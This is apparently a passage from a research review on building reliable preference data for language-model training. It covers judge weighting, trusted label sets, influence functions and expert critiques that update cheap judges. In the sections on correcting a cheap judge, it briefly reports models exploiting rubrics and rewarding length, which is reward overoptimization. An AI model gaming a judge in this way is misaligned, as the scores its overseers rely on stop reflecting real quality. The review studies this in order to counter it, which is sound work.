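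The theorem requires η, the error rate of each sound judge, to be below α/16, where α is the fraction of judges who are sound. If 30% of judges are sound, each of them must be wrong less than 2% of the time. Disagreement between human judges of language models suggests individual error rates of about 11–17%, so the guarantee wouldn't apply to an ordinary crowd. The same way of testing judges might still work.

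### Methods that trust the majority

Many methods for combining judgments use no trusted labels and depend on most judges being reliable. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) combined the preferences of simulated judges to train walking and running robots. It measures how often each pair of judges agrees and gives more weight to judges who fit the main pattern of agreement. With crowds of 7 to 15 judges, most of whom erred between 15% and 40% of the time, this weighting usually produced more accurate labels than a majority vote, especially when some judges were much better than others.

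The method assumes that judges err independently and that at least 51% share the intended goal. In the summary example, the main pattern of agreement is the preference for length. If the longer summary appears first about half the time, the method would give each of the 70 wrong judges about 1.3 times the weight of a sound one, making the result worse than a simple vote.

A small trusted set gives a better basis for the weights, because it measures how often each judge is right. If judges err independently and a judge's accuracy is x, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that the best weight for a choice between two answers is

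log[x/(1 − x)]

A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the better judge can outvote five of the weaker ones but not six. A judge who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses their votes. These weights still overcount judges who share a mistake. Suppose the 30 sound judges in the summary example were right 95% of the time instead of always, which would give each a weight of 2.9. The 70 judges who favor longer answers are right on 80% of pairs, so each would get a weight of 1.4, and they would outweigh the sound judges by 97 to 88 whenever the two groups disagreed. Measuring accuracy separately on pairs where the better answer is shorter would reveal the preference for length.

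Another rule, called "surprisingly popular", tries to find an expert minority without any trusted answers. It picks the answer that more people give than respondents predicted. According to Zeng and Shen, more than 60% of respondents in one study confidently agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg often expect others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than the crowd predicts.

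Ai and colleagues found that this rule was no better than a majority vote for language models, and suggest that the models share fewer of the systematic mistakes the rule depends on. But their main proof assumes that models err independently and do at least as well as guessing, so it gives little information about models that share a mistake. They also replace people's predictions about each other with statistics on how often the models agree. A judge that has never noticed a common mistake can't predict that others will make it.

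### Experts or people with different tastes?

A minority that consistently disagrees with the crowd may know more, or may just have different preferences. Chhan and colleagues treat such a group as holding a different viewpoint that should have its own model. If the question is factual and the minority are experts who are right, this would leave a developer with one model that learns the experts' answer and another that learns the crowd's mistake.

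Treating every difference as an error has its own drawback. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader, who value summaries as follows.

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value, but DPO favours them because it ranks answers by how often they win. Readers A and C each choose a medium summary over a short one 73% of the time. Reader B nearly always chooses the short one, but the strength of B's preference hardly affects the count, so the medium summary wins 50.3% of the time overall. It wins equally often against the long one.

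Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can learn the average value from anonymous comparisons, however many it has. Knowing which labels came from the same person helps. Even two labels per person allow a partial correction to DPO, and feedback from every type of reader on every pair makes it possible to learn the best policy. Developers who might later want to separate experts from everyone else should therefore record who gave each label.

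Knowing who voted for what still doesn't determine whose standard to use. If the groups disagree about facts, an expert can check sources or run a program, which gives a reason to prefer one group. But an expert's label on length or tone mostly adds one more preference, so using a trusted set to choose a group there means choosing whose taste the model will follow.

### Cleaning a dataset with trusted pairs

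Trusted labels can also help to judge the pairs themselves rather than the people who labeled them. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) defines cleaning as removing or correcting mislabeled pairs, and describes three ways to find them: language-model judges, reward-model scores and simple rules. *RLTHF* takes the reward-model approach, training the model partly on human labels and then using it to relabel the rest.

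*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* presents a way to trace a reward model's mistakes back to particular training pairs. It estimates how much the loss on a small trusted set would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −(gradient on the trusted set) × H⁻¹ × (gradient on the training pair)

A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises the loss fastest, and H describes the curvature of the loss. If training on a pair makes the model worse on the trusted set, the pair's influence is positive and its label is suspect. The researchers compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes so they could compute the influence of thousands of pairs.

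To test the method, they took 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and altered 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers in one copy and 4.2% to favour sycophantic answers in another. The trusted set for the length test contained 2,629 pairs whose chosen answers were short and helpful, and the one for the sycophancy test contained 171 pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and objective. In both tests, influence detected the altered labels better than GPT-4o did. They also had people check 100 pairs that influence had flagged in the original data, and 47 had wrong labels, compared with 13 and 33 in two random samples.

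171 pairs is an encouragingly small number, but the researchers chose both trusted sets to expose a bias they already knew about. A trusted set in which the better answer is usually the longer one would not reveal a preference for length. Experts therefore need to include pairs where quality conflicts with any shortcut the cheap judges might be using.

Qu and colleagues tested whether trusted pairs help in setting weights. They trained the same weighting network to lower the loss on trusted pairs (256 for the Reddit summaries and 512 for HH-RLHF, about 0.3% of each dataset) instead of checking that verdicts stayed consistent when a prompt was reworded. The trusted pairs gave a better result in only one of six settings. The lead over plain DPO was 23–59 points with trusted pairs and 24–61 points without them.

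This is weak evidence against trusted labels. Three language models, not experts, produced the trusted labels by reversing those that all three classified as wrong. The added errors were also random, and expert labels help least with random errors. A model that always scores longer answers higher will do so however the prompt is worded, so the consistency check can't detect that bias, but a well-chosen trusted set can.

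Indirect signs of reliability are a poor substitute for checking answers. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports weighting comparisons in six preference datasets by signals such as the annotator's English proficiency or the number of reviews. The weights made no practical difference on four datasets and worsened the results on the other two.

A simpler approach is to show the trusted examples to the AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of reward models, gives its AI judges the guidelines written for human annotators and up to eight comparisons from a trusted set before they label a new pair. The expert work improves the judge itself, so it also helps with answers that no expert has seen.

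### Correcting a cheap judge as the model learns

A judge that is good enough at the start may not stay good enough as training changes the model's answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, repeatedly correct the judge with a cycle of four steps:

1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on a cheap judge's scores.
2. Stop when an expert's scores begin to fall although the cheap judge's are still rising, which is the point of overoptimization.
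3. Have the expert write critiques of the model's latest answers.
4. Use the critiques to update the cheap judge, and continue training.

They tested this on two tasks that no program can grade. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI safety research and planned the best first experiment, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The cheap judge was a copy of the model being trained. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each answer before scoring the answer from 0 to 100.

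Training directly on the expert's scores set the upper limit for improvement. It raised the scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert judgments. For each method that used fewer expert judgments, the table shows how much of that improvement it achieved (the performance gap recovered) and how many fewer judgments it used.

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
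|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Better task prompts, no training | 0% | 25% |
| Judge with updated instructions | up to 35%, 50 times fewer | up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on fewer critiques | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The first row makes the cheap judge look somewhat better than it is, because the expert's scores determined when to stop training. Even so, the two tasks differ greatly. Haiku was already a fairly good judge of research plans, and better instructions did not improve on its 39%.

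The most successful form of instruction was a rubric, a list of criteria with guidance on scoring each one. The expert model wrote it after comparing its own judgments of ten answers with the cheap judge's. Most of the expert budget went to testing rubrics and watching for overoptimization. Only the first update helped much. Later rubrics could restore some agreement with the expert, but the model being trained soon learned to exploit them too.

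Fine-tuning the judge worked much better. But it needed a large first batch of critiques, because training the Qwen judge on a small number made it agree with the expert less than before. The smallest successful version for stories began with 3,000 critiques and added 1,500 at each update.

The timing of the critiques mattered as well as their number. In one test, Ye and Benton restarted the story model's training with judges from different stages. Judges trained on critiques of later answers recovered the full gap, but the judge trained only on critiques of the untrained model's answers did not. An expert who labels everything before training begins may therefore miss the most important mistakes.

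Ye and Benton found that choosing answers that looked especially informative didn't produce a better judge than choosing at random. They tried answers on which the cheap judge was inconsistent, and answers on which it differed most from the expert. *RLTHF*, by contrast, gained a good deal from sending selected pairs to people. One possible reason is that Ye and Benton used the selected answers only to write the judge's instructions, which can include very few examples, whereas *RLTHF* retrained its reward model on thousands.

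### Why written critiques help more than scores

A score of 62 gives the judge one number to match. In a critique, the expert might explain that the ending depends on a coincidence and that two characters speak in the same voice, and the judge can look for both faults in other stories. A judge trained on scores can also learn a shortcut. If the expert's favourite stories happen to be long, the judge can reach good accuracy by rewarding length, and the model in training will soon learn to write longer stories.

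Ye and Benton's results fit this explanation. They trained one story judge to predict only the expert's scores, using as many examples as the largest critique-based version. After every update, the model began to overoptimize within 200 training steps, but this took much longer with judges trained on critiques. In another test, using only the written feedback worked just as well as using it with the expert's scores.

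However, the critique-trained judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score, while the score-trained judge produced a number directly. Some of the advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring rather than from the feedback. A fairer test would train a judge to write its own reasoning but correct only its final scores.

The other main uncertainty comes from the choice of expert. Claude Opus 4.1 gave the feedback on stories and also measured the results, so 100% means the model learned to satisfy that judge. Its instructions included particular tastes, such as a dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings. Human experts get tired, disagree with each other and may write much shorter critiques. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

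Human experts would still be expensive. For stories, cutting the number of judgments by a factor of 50 left about 3,000, so cutting it by a factor of 20 would leave about 7,500. At 20 minutes each and $150 an hour, 7,500 critiques would cost $375,000, compared with about $7.5 million for expert scores throughout. A large laboratory could afford $375,000, but most others could not.

The method also trains on scores rather than preference pairs. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt matter, so the judge mainly has to rank the answers correctly. The same judge could label new pairs for DPO after each update, but Ye and Benton did not test this.

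### What an hour of expert time buys

Critiques are a good use of experts only if they don't take much longer than simpler judgments. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) measured this with long answers about news articles, reviews and research papers. Annotators took 419 seconds on average to rank two answers, and 455 seconds, 9% more, when they also marked the passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons. They evidently spent most of the time reading the answers carefully enough to judge them.

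The model that wrote each answer then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each version became the chosen answer in a pair with the version before it. An hour of ranking yields about 9 preference pairs and an hour of marking about 80, though many of the 80 are small variations on the same answer.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several ways, and four people compared the resulting models' responses to 40 new prompts. The table gives each model's score on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

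| Training | Elo score |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| SFT on the rewritten answers | 1377 |
| Preference training on ranked pairs | 1465 |
| Preference training on the first rewrite only | 1525 |
| Preference training on original and final versions | 1612 |
| Preference training on every step | 1634 |

The last method's lead over ordinary ranking corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, but with so few prompts the true lead could be anywhere from 4 to 247 points. Using every step was not clearly better than pairing the first version with the last, so most of the benefit came from the critiques, not the extra pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues also found that DPO sometimes failed badly on pairs that differed by one small edit, and that a related method designed for similar answers worked best.

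These annotators were not specialists, and the SFT row does not test expert demonstrations, because the model wrote the improved answers itself. Expert demonstrations may do better in some tasks. Shaikh and colleagues' estimate that comparisons would take about ten times as many examples as demonstrations supports this, but it leaves out the time each example takes. A specialist might need an hour to write a legal memo and ten minutes to criticise one.

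Experts may also reveal problems they wouldn't think to write down. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) compares written comments on AI-built websites with critiques inferred from watching people use them. The written comments led to the fewest critiques and generally the smallest changes to the code. They concentrated on filters and checkout pages, while watching people use the sites revealed more problems with search. But the comparison doesn't measure hours spent, and there still seems to be no direct test of critiques, rankings and demonstrations for the same amount of expert time.
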